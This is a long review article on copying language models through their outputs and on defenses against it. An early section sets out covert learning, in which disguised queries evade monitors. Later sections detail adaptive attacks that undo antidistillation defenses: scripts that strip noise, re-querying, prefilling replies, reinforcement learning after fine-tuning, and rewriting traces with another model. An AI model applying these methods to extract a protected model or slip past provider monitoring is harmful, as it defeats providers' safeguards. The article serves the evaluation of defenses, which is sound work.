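The proof relies on the hardness of Learning Parity with Noise (LPN), the problem of finding a secret string of bits k from a list of reports. Each report consists of a random string x and whether the bits of x at the positions where k has a 1 add up to an odd or even number. With enough correct reports, anyone can solve for k by ordinary algebra. If some of the reports are wrong at random, nobody knows an efficient method, and cryptographers use the problem as a basis for encryption.

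The theorem closest to a real machine-learning model concerns decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes/no questions about the input. Canetti and Karchmer assume that LPN is sub-exponentially hard, meaning that it can't be solved even by algorithms with a very long running time, short of exponential. Under this assumption, they prove that there is a covert learning algorithm for every subset of the functions that polynomial-size decision trees can compute, when inputs are drawn uniformly at random. The function being learned can be any function from n bits to a yes or no, since the learner only has to find a nearly best approximation.

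The trick is to disguise the queries. It is easiest to see when f is itself a parity, a function that reports whether certain bits of its input add up to an odd or even number:

1. The learner asks for n random inputs and their answers.
2. It secretly picks some of these inputs, adds them together bit by bit, and flips a few bits of the result. This is the mask.
3. It adds the mask to the question it really wants to ask, and sends the sum.
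4. It subtracts the answers for the inputs that it picked, which it already has, from the reply.

This works because the parity of a sum is the sum of the parities, and the learner can tolerate the errors from the few flipped bits. The observer can't tell the query from a random string without solving the learning parity with noise (LPN) problem. With decision trees, the learner can't decode any single reply, but it can recover what it needs from all of them together.

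Because of the privacy condition, any efficient monitor that looks only at the queries and answers, and that accepts a customer who asks about uniformly random inputs, must accept the covert learner almost as often. Otherwise the monitor could tell the real record from the fake one. Canetti and Karchmer conclude that their result raises concerns about defenses that sort honest customers from attackers by their queries. Karchmer (2023) studies the limits of such defenses in *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses*.

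The theorem's setting is very different from that of language models. The theorem covers functions that take a string of bits and return one bit, and its learner hides among customers who send random strings. Few people send random strings to a chatbot, so a monitor could catch the masked queries by refusing gibberish. A provider also sees payment details, network addresses and links between accounts, which the theorem leaves out. Later work hasn't closed the gap. *Covert Quantum Learning* (2025) removes the hardness assumption but moves to learning from quantum data.

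In one way, though, copying a language model undetected may be easier than learning covertly in the theorem's setting. Covert learning is interesting only when random examples aren't enough to learn from, because otherwise the observer could learn the function too. But student models learn a lot from a teacher's replies to ordinary questions, so an attacker can ask what honest customers ask.

### What no theorem covers

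None of these theorems gives the kind of guarantee a provider would want when deciding whether to deploy a defense. An example would be that if honest customers lose at most 2 points of accuracy, then any attacker limited to Q queries, but free to filter, reword and retrain, gets a student that scores at most s.

The distillation game comes closest, but it measures the customer's loss as divergence from the ordinary model. Replacing a word with a synonym can add as much divergence as replacing a correct digit with a wrong one, though only the wrong digit hurts the customer. The game also measures the student's success by the average value of its training replies rather than by its score after training. Finally, it requires the student to stay close to the distribution of replies that the provider released. An attacker who has another model reword every reply may train on text that the defended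 teacher would almost never write, and the game doesn't cover that case.

Proving the guarantee requires showing how well a pre-trained network does after training on any dataset that an attacker could build from the defended replies. Nobody can predict this with current theory, even for one given dataset. Nobody in this literature has proved the opposite either, that every defense that lowers customers' results by less than 2 points must fail against an attacker who rewords and filters. The claim that useful outputs can always be distilled therefore remains a conjecture for language models with realistic budgets.

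## Experiments in which the attacker does not adapt

Most published tests of output-level defenses have the same design. The researchers choose an open model as the teacher, send it a fixed set of prompts, and collect replies with and without the defense. They then train one copy of a student model on each set of replies and compare the copies on a benchmark. Each student trains on the replies as the teacher returned them, so the simulated attacker does not adapt to the defense.

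For a given student and set of prompts, a test against a passive attacker gives an upper limit on a defense's protection, because an adaptive attacker can always use the passive method. If a defense removes only 5% of a passive student's gain, it can't remove more from an adaptive attacker's. A large effect on a passive student is much weaker evidence that a defense works, because an attacker who adapts may undo it. For example, the reweighting student that Allouah and colleagues trained recovered most of the gain that antidistillation sampling had removed from a passive student. Javaheri and colleagues report that such defenses break easily once the attacker adds reinforcement learning.

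### Antidistillation sampling

Yash Savani, Kolter and colleagues published antidistillation sampling in April 2025. To use it, the provider needs a proxy student, a task to protect, such as solving maths problems, and a loss ℓ that measures how badly the proxy does on that task.

The method favours tokens that would raise ℓ if the proxy trained on them. Trying out each token is far too slow, because it takes a separate training step and a separate evaluation for every token in the vocabulary, at every position in the reply. But for a small training step of size η on token w, the rise in ℓ is approximately

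η · ⟨∇ℓ, ∇log p(w)⟩

Here ∇ℓ is the direction in which a change to the proxy's parameters raises its loss fastest, and ∇log p(w) is the direction in which training on w moves them. The brackets stand for the inner product, which is large when the two directions agree. The inner product doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so the same number also gives how much more likely w becomes when the proxy's parameters move along ∇ℓ. That takes one move for all tokens together, so the method becomes practical:

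1. Before serving anyone, the provider computes g = ∇ℓ once and stores a second copy of the proxy with its parameters shifted by εg, where ε is tiny (10⁻⁴ in the experiments). The shifted copy is slightly worse at the task.
2. At each position in a reply, the provider runs both copies on the text so far and computes, for every token, Δ(w) = [log p(w; shifted) − log p(w; original)] / ε. Tokens that the worse copy favours get a positive value.
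3. It adds λΔ(w) to the teacher's log-probability for w, rescales so that the probabilities sum to one, and draws the next token.

λ sets the strength of the adjustment. Suppose the teacher gives "so" a probability of 0.6 and "hmm" 0.4, and λΔ is −0.5 for "so" and +0.5 for "hmm". After the adjustment, "so" has 0.36 and "hmm" has 0.64. If "so" had started at 0.99, the same adjustment would have lowered it only to 0.97. A small λ therefore mostly changes word choices where the teacher's probabilities are close, while a large λ can override the teacher's preference anywhere.

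Savani and Kolter's group tested antidistillation sampling with the same teacher, proxy and student that Allouah and colleagues later adopted. They compared it with raising the teacher's temperature, which also makes its replies noisier and harder to learn from. On GSM8K, raising the temperature made the student do worse than it would have without distillation only when the teacher's accuracy had fallen to 20%. With antidistillation sampling, the teacher still scored 70% when the student dropped below that baseline.

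The undefended teacher scores 87% to 89% in later reruns, so a score of 70% is a loss of about a fifth. This matches the trade-off Libon and colleagues describe.

The defense damages the text more than the accuracy figures suggest. Kolter and his co-authors print sample replies at three strengths of the defense. When the teacher's accuracy is 82%, a problem about a girl saving for a wallet gets a normal solution, apart from a sudden reference to "Stingy Betty". At 71%, the reasoning on a problem about a painter's monthly sales consists of the word "fiber" repeated several times and a statement that the model's role is to provide XML-RPC requests, but a clean and correct worked solution follows. At 28%, the reasoning on a question about jaguars and beetles is mostly repeated fragments of English and Chinese, though the final answer, 1,080, is still correct.

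Garbled replies can earn marks partly because of the scoring method. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* uses answer forcing, a technique adopted from the antidistillation sampling experiments. The researchers let the model write its reasoning, append a cue for the final answer, and read the answer from at most the next 32 tokens. This makes answers easy to extract, but a reply can get full marks even if no customer would accept it as an explanation.

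Choosing λ is also harder than one trade-off curve suggests. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Hartman, Javaraman and colleagues (2026) reran the method with the same teacher and proxy. (Savani is a co-author of both papers.) At one setting, the teacher's accuracy fell only from 54.7% to 53.8% on MATH but from 88.9% to 38.6% on GSM8K. It looks as if a provider would have to tune λ separately for each kind of question, and customers don't label their questions. Hartman and colleagues also found that about 59% of the average defended trace had no meaningful content.

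### Defenses that change the reasoning and keep the answer

Several later defenses avoid the loss of accuracy by altering only the reasoning trace. One of them, DOGe (Defensive Output Generation), retrains the teacher's last layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score for every token. Over 100 steps, the provider trains this layer to keep producing good solutions while moving its probabilities for the reasoning tokens, but not the final answer, away from those of a proxy student. After training, the defense adds no overhead per reply. *DOGe* reports that a defended 7-billion-parameter teacher gained 1.5 points on GSM8K and lost at most 2.4 on two tests of commonsense reasoning. A student built on Gemma-3-1B lost 22.7 points on GSM8K and 39.0 on one of the commonsense tests.

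It is unclear which baseline those students' losses are measured against. The text of *DOGe* defines it as a student trained on undefended replies, but the caption of the main chart describes it as the student before any distillation. If the caption is right, the defended replies made the student worse than it was before distillation, and the result doesn't show how much of the gain from distillation the defense removes. The defense is also sensitive to its strength setting. At a third of the default strength the protection is modest, and at about three times the default both teacher and student fall to nearly zero.

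*Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2025) introduces PART, which rewrites the trace after the teacher has finished it. In supervised fine-tuning, tokens that the student doesn't expect change it much more than tokens it does. Many of the unexpected tokens are self-talk, such as "Hmm" and "Wait", which tells a reader almost nothing. PART deletes the self-talk and then moves each intermediate conclusion in front of the steps that support it. A reader can follow a lemma stated before its proof, but a model that learns to write this way has to produce each conclusion before working it out. A model with 1.5 billion parameters does the rewriting, which adds about 4% extra computation.

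Ding and colleagues trained students of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on original traces and on traces rewritten by PART. Averaged over four tests of maths, programming and science, students trained on the rewritten traces scored 9% to 22% lower than those trained on the originals. The 32-billion-parameter student scored 46.88 instead of 54.17 on AIME 2024, a set of hard competition problems. These losses are moderate, and without the students' scores before training, we can't tell what share of the gain PART removed. The evidence that the traces remain useful to customers is better than for most defenses. Thirty-one people compared traces in pairs, and most found the rewritten ones about as informative as the originals and clearly more informative than summaries.

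TraceGuard deletes sentences. It relies on earlier research which found that a few sentences in a trace, called thought anchors, have an outsized influence on the final answer. Most of them state a plan or a doubt, such as "Wait, I made a mistake". Hartman and colleagues look for likely anchors and delete up to k of them, starting with expressions of doubt and never touching the statement of the problem or the final answer. The method needs no proxy student. Student accuracy fell as k rose, and an added comparison with deleting random sentences led Hartman and colleagues to attribute the drop to the anchors. (A later version of the paper calls the method TARS.)

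Deleting sentences from the traces left the teacher's accuracy at 54.7% on MATH and 88.9% on GSM8K, however many were removed, because the deletions happen after the teacher has reached its answer. They did make the traces read less well. A model that graded coherence, fluency and completeness gave the original MATH traces 4.62, traces with 10 deletions 4.05, and traces with 30 deletions 2.56. On GSM8K, where solutions are short, 15 deletions lowered the grade from 4.89 to 1.73. A customer who reads such a trace may see a mistake and its correction without the sentence that connects them.

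So teacher accuracy can't fully measure the loss of utility from a defense that leaves the answer unchanged by design. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) makes the same point about antidistillation sampling and calls for tests of how fluent and usable the traces are. The problem also affects the most striking passive result. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* reports that students fell to about 10% on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, which is what they would score by guessing. The GSM8K traces from the same project were nearly empty, so a student's collapse there may only mean that it had little to learn from. A variant that replaced just 30 tokens in each trace, leaving most of the text in place, had a limited effect.

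### Nine simple defenses on one pair of models

The researchers who devised these methods each tested their own, with different set-ups. Jiang instead tested nine simpler defenses in a single pipeline, DistillGuard. The teacher was Qwen3-14B and the student Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, both from Alibaba. Jiang collected the teacher's replies to 10,000 prompts once (3,000 on maths, 3,000 on programming and 4,000 open-ended), applied each defense to the same replies, and trained a new student on each version.

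The defenses fall into three groups. In the rewording defenses, a second model paraphrased every reply with more or less freedom. In the poisoning defenses, the teacher wrote plausible but wrong solutions to a random share of the prompts. The others withheld text by stripping out the reasoning or cutting replies off at a fixed length. The benchmarks were 500 competition maths problems, 164 Python problems, and 80 multi-turn conversations that another model graded from 1 to 10. The last column gives the share of its own score that the teacher lost, averaged over the three benchmarks, which shows how much worse each defense made the replies for customers.

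| Defense | Student, maths | Student, code | Student, chat | Teacher's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | – |
| Light rewording | 66.0% | 92.7% | 8.08 | 3.0% |
| Moderate rewording | 63.4% | 90.9% | 8.24 | 3.4% |
| Free rewording | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | 7.0% |
| 5% wrong replies | 66.6% | 91.5% | 7.84 | 1.7% |
| 15% wrong replies | 65.6% | 89.0% | 7.75 | 5.2% |
| 30% wrong replies | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 9.8% |
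| Reasoning removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 31.1% |
| Cut at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | 4.6% |
| Cut at 1,024 tokens | 67.4% | 89.0% | 8.11 | 1.4% |

Rewording had no measurable effect. With 500 problems, the standard error of a score near 67% is about 2 points, so maths scores between 63.4% and 69.4% are hard to distinguish from no effect, especially as the strongest rewording gave the highest score. That version also had the best chat score, possibly because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reworded the replies, graded the conversations and was the student's starting point. Jiang acknowledges that a judge may favour its own model family.

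When 30% of the replies were wrong, the student's chat score fell from 8.20 to 7.63, with no clear effect on its maths or code. The teacher's own maths score, which reflects the quality of the answers customers get, fell by 23.5%, while the student's fell by less than 2%. This defense is worse than none, because it reduced maths performance over ten times as much for customers as for the copier. One possible explanation is that the wrong solutions are wrong in many different ways, while the correct ones share a method that the student can learn.

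Removing the reasoning was the only defense with a large effect, and only on maths, where it probably spoiled many of the teacher's answers too. The student scored 31.4%, which Jiang reports is well below its score before it saw any of the teacher's replies. Cutting replies short had a much smaller effect. With replies cut off at 512 tokens, the student lost 3.4 points on maths, barely outside the noise, and the teacher lost 13% of its maths score.

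Jiang's measure of a defense is the defended student's score divided by that of the student trained on undefended replies. A ratio near 1 can mean that the defense failed, or that the student learned little from the teacher even without the defense. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is already a capable model, and the tables don't include its scores before training. Training on reworded replies was about as good as training on the originals, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because neither may have taught the student much.

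### Small students and short training

A passive test gives an upper bound on how well a defense works, but only for the models tested. Jiang points out that copying within one model family may be easier than copying across families, so a defense that failed on two Qwen models might do better when the student is a Llama model. Antidistillation sampling and DOGe were tested against students from other families, but those students had only 1 to 3 billion parameters, and the teachers had only 7 or 8 billion. Companies that copy commercial models presumably start from much stronger students.

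Stronger students may lose less. In Ding and colleagues' results for one set of training traces, PART reduced the 1.5-billion-parameter student's average score by about 20% and the 32-billion-parameter student's by about 9%. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter students lost 15% and 18%, so the trend isn't smooth, and a model that already scores above 90% on one of the four tests has less to lose there. Still, a 1-billion-parameter student probably isn't a good guide to how much a large laboratory's student would lose.

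The training runs are short too. Savani and Kolter's group trained its students for four passes over the data, and Jiang for three. Both used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by leaving the original parameters fixed and training a small addition to them. Jiang's 10,000 prompts are about 1/1,600 of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic counted in three campaigns. Only Ding and colleagues checked whether more data helps the attacker. Drawing on a collection of 114,000 traces, they found that students trained on many rewritten traces still did worse than students trained on fewer original ones. If that holds at larger scale, a passive attacker won't be able to make up for the defense by collecting more of the same defended text.

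### Copying a commercial judge

In *JUDGESTEALER*, Sun, Lin and colleagues (2026) copied the ability to grade other models' work from targets that included commercial models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A grade contains much less text for a defense to alter than a maths solution or a program does.

Sun and colleagues' attacker has the judge score one response at a time. If one response gets an 8 and another a 5, the attacker can infer that the judge prefers the first, and a set of scores gives a ranking. To check that judges are consistent enough for this to work, Sun and colleagues compared the inferred preferences with the judges' direct comparisons, and the two matched 88.7% of the time on average. A single query therefore helps train the student to score, compare and rank. The attacker also chooses its next queries by looking for responses on which the student's judgment is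 uncertain, that differ from earlier ones, or that may reveal the judge's biases.

The resulting students reached accuracies of up to 73.3% for scores, 87.0% for comparisons and 71.6% for rankings. The attacks needed only about 2,000 queries on a normal budget and about 300 on a low one.

Sun and colleagues also tested the attack against a defense that perturbs the judge's outputs to hinder distillation, and report that the attack remained effective. This is unsurprising, since any change to a score makes it wrong. The method may also absorb small errors, because it trains the student to treat neighbouring scores as similar. This attacker chooses its questions cleverly but does not adapt to the defense. An attacker that asked for each score several times and averaged the results should therefore do at least as well, if it could afford the extra queries.

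## Experiments in which the attacker adapts

Three groups have tested attacks adapted to antidistillation sampling. Allouah and colleagues let the student reweight the replies it already had. Libon and colleagues changed how the attacker queries the model and cleans up the replies. Javaheri and colleagues changed what the attacker does after fine-tuning.

### The three-part threat model

Libon and colleagues describe a threat model as a triple (Q, D, P), where Q is the query budget, D the data budget and P the interface profile. Earlier tests almost always set Q equal to D, with one query for each prompt in a benchmark. An attacker with Q larger than D can repeat a query when a reply is wrong, while one with Q smaller than D must choose which prompts to query.

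In practice, money, rate limits and the provider's monitoring restrict the budget Q, though an attacker can raise Q by spreading requests over more accounts. The limit on the budget D is the labour of writing prompts that draw out the abilities the attacker wants.

The interface profile describes what happens at each stage of a request:

- *Input.* Besides the prompt, a customer may be able to set the temperature, write a system prompt (standing instructions for the model), hold a conversation over several turns, or write the first words of the model's reply.
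- *Processing.* The provider may filter the reply, cut it off at some length or summarize its reasoning before sending it.
- *Output.* The customer receives text and sometimes also token probabilities or the model's calls to software tools.

Everything the attacker does on its own machines counts as free, since the provider can't control it. A test that doesn't let the attacker clean its data therefore overstates the protection. Counting this work as free is a simplification, because having a language model clean up 16 million exchanges would cost a significant amount of money. But in the retest of antidistillation sampling, the clean-up that mattered most was a simple text-processing script.

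### The retest of antidistillation sampling

Libon and colleagues used the same teacher, proxy and student (Llama-3.2-3B) as the original experiments. They fixed D at 5,231 questions, which is 70% of the GSM8K training set, and kept the original fine-tuning recipe. They concentrated on five strengths of the defense (λ = 0.0553, 0.0632, 0.0711, 0.0868 and 0.107). At all five, the teacher still answers at least 70% of the questions correctly.

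The baseline was students trained on a teacher whose temperature had been raised until it was as inaccurate as the defended teacher. In this range, raising the temperature hardly hurts the student, so a student that matches the baseline has avoided nearly all of the defense's effect.

**Deleting repeated passages.** The first attacker makes 5,231 calls, one per question, and runs a script over the replies. The script shortens any run of five or more identical characters to one, deletes lines that repeat the line before, and collapses repeated phrases of up to six tokens. One defended reply works out how many minutes Larry spends on his dog each day. It reaches the correct answer, 72, then adds the stray word "Palest" and a long column of lines reading "xD". The script removes the column but leaves the solution and "Palest" in place.

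This was enough to raise the student above its pre-distillation score at all five strengths. With unmodified replies, the student had fallen below that score at the higher strengths, which made the defended text look worthless to an attacker.

More elaborate cleaning helped the attacker further. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, marked tokens that looked like noise, and the attacker deleted them along with the repetitions. GPT-4o mini could not add text, so it contributed no reasoning of its own. After this cleaning, the student lost roughly as much accuracy as the teacher. Antidistillation sampling is meant to make the student lose much more than the teacher, so the cleaning removed most of its advantage.

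Other approaches helped less. Having the student model rephrase its own training data gave a similar result at first, but accuracy then levelled off at around 40%. Discarding replies with wrong answers helped only slightly. Deleting tokens to which the student assigned low probability made results worse when added to the script. Inserting "hmm" and "wait", the self-talk that PART removes, made little difference.

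**Asking again after wrong answers.** Next, the attacker still made 5,231 calls in total but used some of them for second, third or fourth attempts at questions the teacher had got wrong. This covered fewer questions, but more of the answers were correct. The student did about as well as with the script alone.

**Making more calls.** The student improved steadily as Q rose to 1.5, 2, 3 and 4 times D, with up to two extra attempts per question. At the three weakest defense strengths, 10,462 calls (2D) brought it almost to the yardstick. The two strongest settings needed more calls. The same extra calls made almost no difference to students of the raised-temperature teacher, so the improvement came from getting around the defense rather than from more data.

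This requires the attacker to make twice as many calls. The defense also nearly triples the time it takes to generate GSM8K replies. If prices rose in proportion, an ordinary customer's bill would nearly triple and the attacker's would rise almost sixfold. That would be a real cost to the attacker, but the provider would have to impose a large part of it on every customer.

**Fixing the first word.** Some services let customers prefill the model's reply, meaning they write its opening and the model continues from there. Libon and colleagues began every reply with the word "First", which requires no extra calls. The student gained about 5 more percentage points at every query budget. With the larger budgets, it came close to the yardstick at all five strengths.

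One word has this effect because the defense mostly changes the teacher's choices where the teacher is uncertain. Libon and colleagues found that the defense changed the teacher's top choice more often at positions where the teacher was more uncertain, and that fixing the first word lowered the uncertainty over the rest of the reply. The start of the reasoning is also one of the places where the defense most often inserts irrelevant tokens.

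Attackers can use this method only if the provider allows prefill. DeepSeek's interface does, but Anthropic withdrew it starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Withdrawing it may not be enough, because Libon and colleagues expect any input that makes the reply more predictable to weaken the defense. An ordinary prompt instruction to number the steps and start with "First" might have some of the same effect, though they didn't test this.

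They also left out several stronger attacks, such as letting the attacker choose the most useful questions or see token probabilities, because they aimed only to show that modest changes reverse the conclusion. Every experiment used one set of school maths problems, GSM8K, and the attacker could check replies against its answer key. An attacker who writes new questions would have to use a weaker check, such as taking the most common answer over several attempts.

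### How many calls a fair test should allow

Conclusions about antidistillation sampling depend heavily on Q, so the choice of Q needs justification. The matched-utility budget bases Q on the number of tries customers now need.

Suppose the defended teacher answers a question correctly with probability p on each try, and that the tries are independent. The first correct answer comes on try n with probability (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹p, so the expected number of tries is

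Σ n(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹p = 1/p

A customer who asks each of D questions until the answer is correct makes D/p calls on average, so the matched-utility budget is Q = D/p.

If the defended teacher is right 70% of the time, each question takes about 1.43 tries, so 5,231 questions take about 7,470 calls. With an undefended teacher that is right 89% of the time, they would take about 5,880, so the defense adds roughly 1,600 calls.

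This example is idealized because some questions are harder than others. If the teacher answered half of the questions correctly 95% of the time and the other half 45% of the time, its overall accuracy would still be 70%, but the average number of tries would be (1/0.95 + 1/0.45)/2 ≈ 1.64, which would account for about 8,570 calls. No number of tries would be enough for a question that the teacher never gets right.

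Libon and colleagues therefore estimated the number of tries by asking each question up to 16 times and averaging over those that the teacher solved. More than 90% of the questions qualified at the five strengths they focused on. Leaving out the rest makes the estimate too low, which favours the defense. Even so, at the higher of these strengths the matched-utility budget brought the student close to the yardstick. (They interpolated this result between the budgets they had measured.)

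Outside the five strengths, the matched-utility budget became very large. At λ = 0.182, only 67% of the questions got a correct answer within 16 tries, and the matched budget exceeded 4D. At the strongest settings, extra calls no longer helped the student much, but such a teacher would also be of very little use to a customer.

### Training further after copying

All of these tests measure the student right after fine-tuning. Javaheri and colleagues object that a serious attacker would then apply reinforcement learning, as developers of reasoning models normally do. They tested antidistillation sampling again with that step added.

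The teacher was a version of Qwen2.5-1.5B already trained with reinforcement learning, and the student was Qwen2.5-0.5B. The defense was tested at three strengths, which cut the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% of its original value. After fine-tuning, students trained on the defended replies did worse than those trained on ordinary replies. The students then went through reinforcement learning.

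At the first two strengths, the students nearly caught up with the one trained on ordinary replies, and they beat a student that had gone through reinforcement learning without any distillation. The defended replies had therefore taught them something that lasted. The gap remained at the third strength, but Javaheri and colleagues attributed this to the teacher being very bad by that point.

Their explanation distinguishes a model's accuracy on one try from its chance of solving a problem at least once in many tries. Fine-tuning on a teacher's text spreads the student's probability over a wider range of solutions. That can lower its accuracy on a single try, but it makes more problems solvable within, say, a hundred tries. Reinforcement learning then makes the successful attempts more likely. On this account, if a defense makes the student less accurate on its first try but leaves the wider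 range of solutions in place, reinforcement learning can repair the damage.

The models in this test are small, and both come from the same family. Javaheri and colleagues lacked the computing power to run the combined training on students larger than 3 billion parameters. The method also needs a way to score attempts, which is harder to find in some subjects than in mathematics. Still, the test shows that a gap measured after fine-tuning may not remain in the finished model.

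### Trace rewriting

Repeated words and stray tokens are easy to find and delete. Hartman and colleagues make the same criticism of DOGe, saying that a small language model could flag the spoiled replies. Newer defenses try to produce text that looks normal.

In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues have a second model rewrite each reasoning trace before the customer sees it. The simplest version asks this model to make the trace unhelpful for distillation while keeping the final answer. A stronger version searches for a better instruction:

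1. A language model proposes several instructions, given the earlier ones and their scores.
2. The rewriter applies each instruction to 100 GSM8K traces.
3. Three small proxy students train on the results, and the instruction's score is the average accuracy they lose.

After five rounds, the best instruction asked for an "esoteric, formal, and densely technical lexicon". The teacher was the same 7-billion-parameter model as in the other experiments, and the rewriter was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The table gives the students' accuracy after training on ordinary traces, rewritten traces, or final answers without reasoning.

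| Test | Student | Ordinary traces | Rewritten traces | Answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama-3.2-1B | 30.1% | 5.9% | 4.2% |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.2-3B | 57.7% | 8.6% | 5.2% |
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 74.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% |
| MATH | Llama-3.2-1B | 8.2% | 5.3% | 6.5% |
| MATH | Llama-3.2-3B | 15.4% | 8.2% | 6.8% |
| MATH | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 44.2% | 13.7% | 10.4% |

The rewritten traces taught the students little more than answers alone did. On GSM8K the reason may be that the published traces were nearly empty. Ma and colleagues also asked the teacher to write in the same obscure vocabulary from the start, with no rewriter. Students trained on those replies came within 3% of students trained on ordinary ones, so difficult vocabulary doesn't seem to be the reason the rewritten traces taught so little.

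The MATH traces evidently kept more of their content. A model graded 150 of them for coherence, naturalness and readability, giving the rewritten versions 3.83 out of 5 and the originals 4.01.

The effect also depends on the rewriter. The Llama-3.2-3B student scored 23.6% on GSM8K with a 20-billion-parameter rewriter and 30.2% with a 7-billion-parameter one. With a 120-billion-parameter teacher, rewriting lowered the same student's score from 54.5% to 19.9%. That teacher's accuracy hardly changed, whereas the smaller teacher had gained almost 3 points because the large rewriter corrected its mistakes. A provider whose best model is the teacher can't count on such a gain.

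Ma and colleagues tested two adaptive attacks. In one, the attacker paraphrased the traces with Parrot, a tool from 2021, before training the student on them. In the other, the attacker used a training method that gives more weight to the informative steps of a trace. Both attacks produced a worse student than plain fine-tuning on the same traces did. Ma and colleagues attribute the first result to Parrot destroying the structure of the reasoning.

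An attacker who saw these results would go back to plain fine-tuning. The results show that two particular methods fail, and neither is much like the methods that worked against antidistillation sampling. The attacker never asked a question twice or had a strong language model restore the traces to plain English. Ma and colleagues say that their experiments focus on supervised fine-tuning and that other kinds of distillation need testing. Reinforcement learning is an obvious candidate because the defense keeps the final answers correct by design, so an attacker with new questions could use those answers to score the student's own attempts.

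If the trace still contains the steps in obscure language, a strong rewriter could probably translate them back and break this defense. If the trace contains only the answer, it would have to invent the reasoning, and the student would learn mostly from the attacker's rewriter.

### Stylistic corruption

Another defense has since undergone the strong-rewriter test. Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Antidistillation is Cheap*, change the teacher's style while it writes. They start from earlier research suggesting that distilled models improve largely by imitating a teacher's style of reasoning, which would make style worth corrupting. Their defense uses these four styles:

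- *Scratchpad*: terse, informal thinking aloud.
- *Distractor*: a digression on an unrelated subject, then the solution.
- *Dead-end*: a wrong method first, then a correction.
- *Jargon*: dense technical vocabulary, much like the text that the best trace-rewriting instruction asks for.

The provider doesn't put the style in the prompt, where a customer could countermand it. It collects 200 pairs of plain and styled replies and records the model's internal activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) on each. The average difference gives a direction v̂, scaled to length one, that corresponds to the style. While the model generates a reply to a suspected copier, the provider changes the activation x at certain layers to

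x + α‖x‖v̂

where ‖x‖ is the size of the activation and α, between 0.03 and 0.1 in the experiments, sets the strength. The provider picks one of the four styles for each request using a secret key, so that the same question can come back in different styles. This is cheap. Twenty GSM8K replies took 236 seconds, compared with 200 without the defense and 719 with antidistillation sampling.

With Google's Gemma-3-12b-it as the teacher, the mixed styles lowered the GSM8K accuracy of three students (Qwen2.5-3B, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B) by about 9% to 11%. The strongest student, Qwen3-8B, lost 6% to 7%. The effect was much smaller on multiple-choice tests. A single style could have a larger effect, and the distractor style alone lowered Qwen2.5-3B's GSM8K accuracy by up to 32%. These effects are modest compared with those reported for trace rewriting, but the replies still contain full solutions.

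Ngo and Chattopadhyay first tried an attacker who tells the model to write plain English and ignore any instruction to use jargon. This worked when the provider had asked for jargon in the prompt but failed, at least in the example they print, when the provider had changed the model's activations. They then put the replies through DIPPER, a paraphraser that reorders sentences and replaces words across whole paragraphs. Students trained on the paraphrased replies still did worse than students trained on ordinary replies.

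Finally, Ngo and Chattopadhyay had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct rewrite every reply. The instruction, which didn't mention the four styles, asked the model to keep every fact, calculation and answer, drop irrelevant remarks, and write in a plain, consistent tone without changing the order of the steps. The rewriting undid the defense, and the three styles that had lengthened the replies (distractor, dead-end and jargon) were easy to learn from, which they attribute to the extra detail in the long replies. They concede that the defense has "limited robustness against a capable adaptive attacker".

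The result also suggests why DIPPER failed, and why Parrot failed against trace rewriting. A paraphraser that only varies the wording keeps digressions and wrong turns because it does not identify them as defects, whereas a general language model can recognise a passage on an unrelated subject and delete it. A defense that withstands a paraphraser may therefore fail against an ordinary open language model.

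This result may not fully carry over to commercial teachers. The rewriter had 14 billion parameters and the teacher 12 billion, so the rewriter could probably have solved most of the problems by itself. Someone copying a leading commercial model would use a rewriter weaker than the teacher, and some of the problems might be too hard for it. Jiang's 7-billion-parameter rewriter did little to reduce the value of a 14-billion-parameter teacher's replies as training data, which suggests that the gap between rewriter and teacher can be fairly wide. None of these experiments separately tested problems that were too hard for the rewriter.

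Ngo and Chattopadhyay didn't test an attacker who asks each question several times. The style changes from one request to the next, so that attacker could keep the plainest reply. They also didn't add reinforcement learning, but that might matter less here because the students had lost little to begin with.

The defense also relies on a detector, because the provider steers only its replies to customers it suspects. Ngo and Chattopadhyay assume that a detector exists, and simulate its misses by steering only part of the training data. Students did clearly worse when 75% or more of the replies were steered. When 50% or less were steered, they did about as well as students trained on ordinary replies. An attacker whose requests the detector catches only half the time would therefore lose almost nothing, even without rewriting any replies.

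## Earlier defenses that were broken, and what a sound test includes

Companies sold access to classifiers by the query long before they sold chatbots, and researchers have tested defenses for those services since at least 2016. Like antidistillation sampling, most of those defenses did badly once someone adapted the attack to them.

### Classifiers sold by query

*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), by Florian Tramèr and colleagues, copied the simple models that Amazon and BigML hosted at the time. One common type, logistic regression, takes a list of d numbers x and returns a probability p. Rearranging its formula gives

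log(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + β

where the weights w and the constant β are all there is to the model. Each query gives the attacker one linear equation, so d + 1 queries are enough to solve for everything. Tramèr's group trained a classifier of handwritten digits on Amazon's service, then copied it perfectly with 650 queries, at a cost of 7 cents.

An obvious defense is to round the probabilities, which makes the equations inexact. Rounding to four or five decimal places, as BigML already did, had no effect on these attacks. Rounding to two or three places weakened them, but they still did far better than an attack that used no probabilities.

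The extreme version of this defense returns only the label. The attacker must then search for inputs where the label changes, which took about 50 times as many queries for two-class models and about 100 times as many for models with more classes. Copying the digit classifier took 65,000 queries, which cost $6.50 at Amazon's price. Small neural networks took about 108,000 queries on average, and copying them this way probably would not save an attacker any money, according to the 2016 paper.

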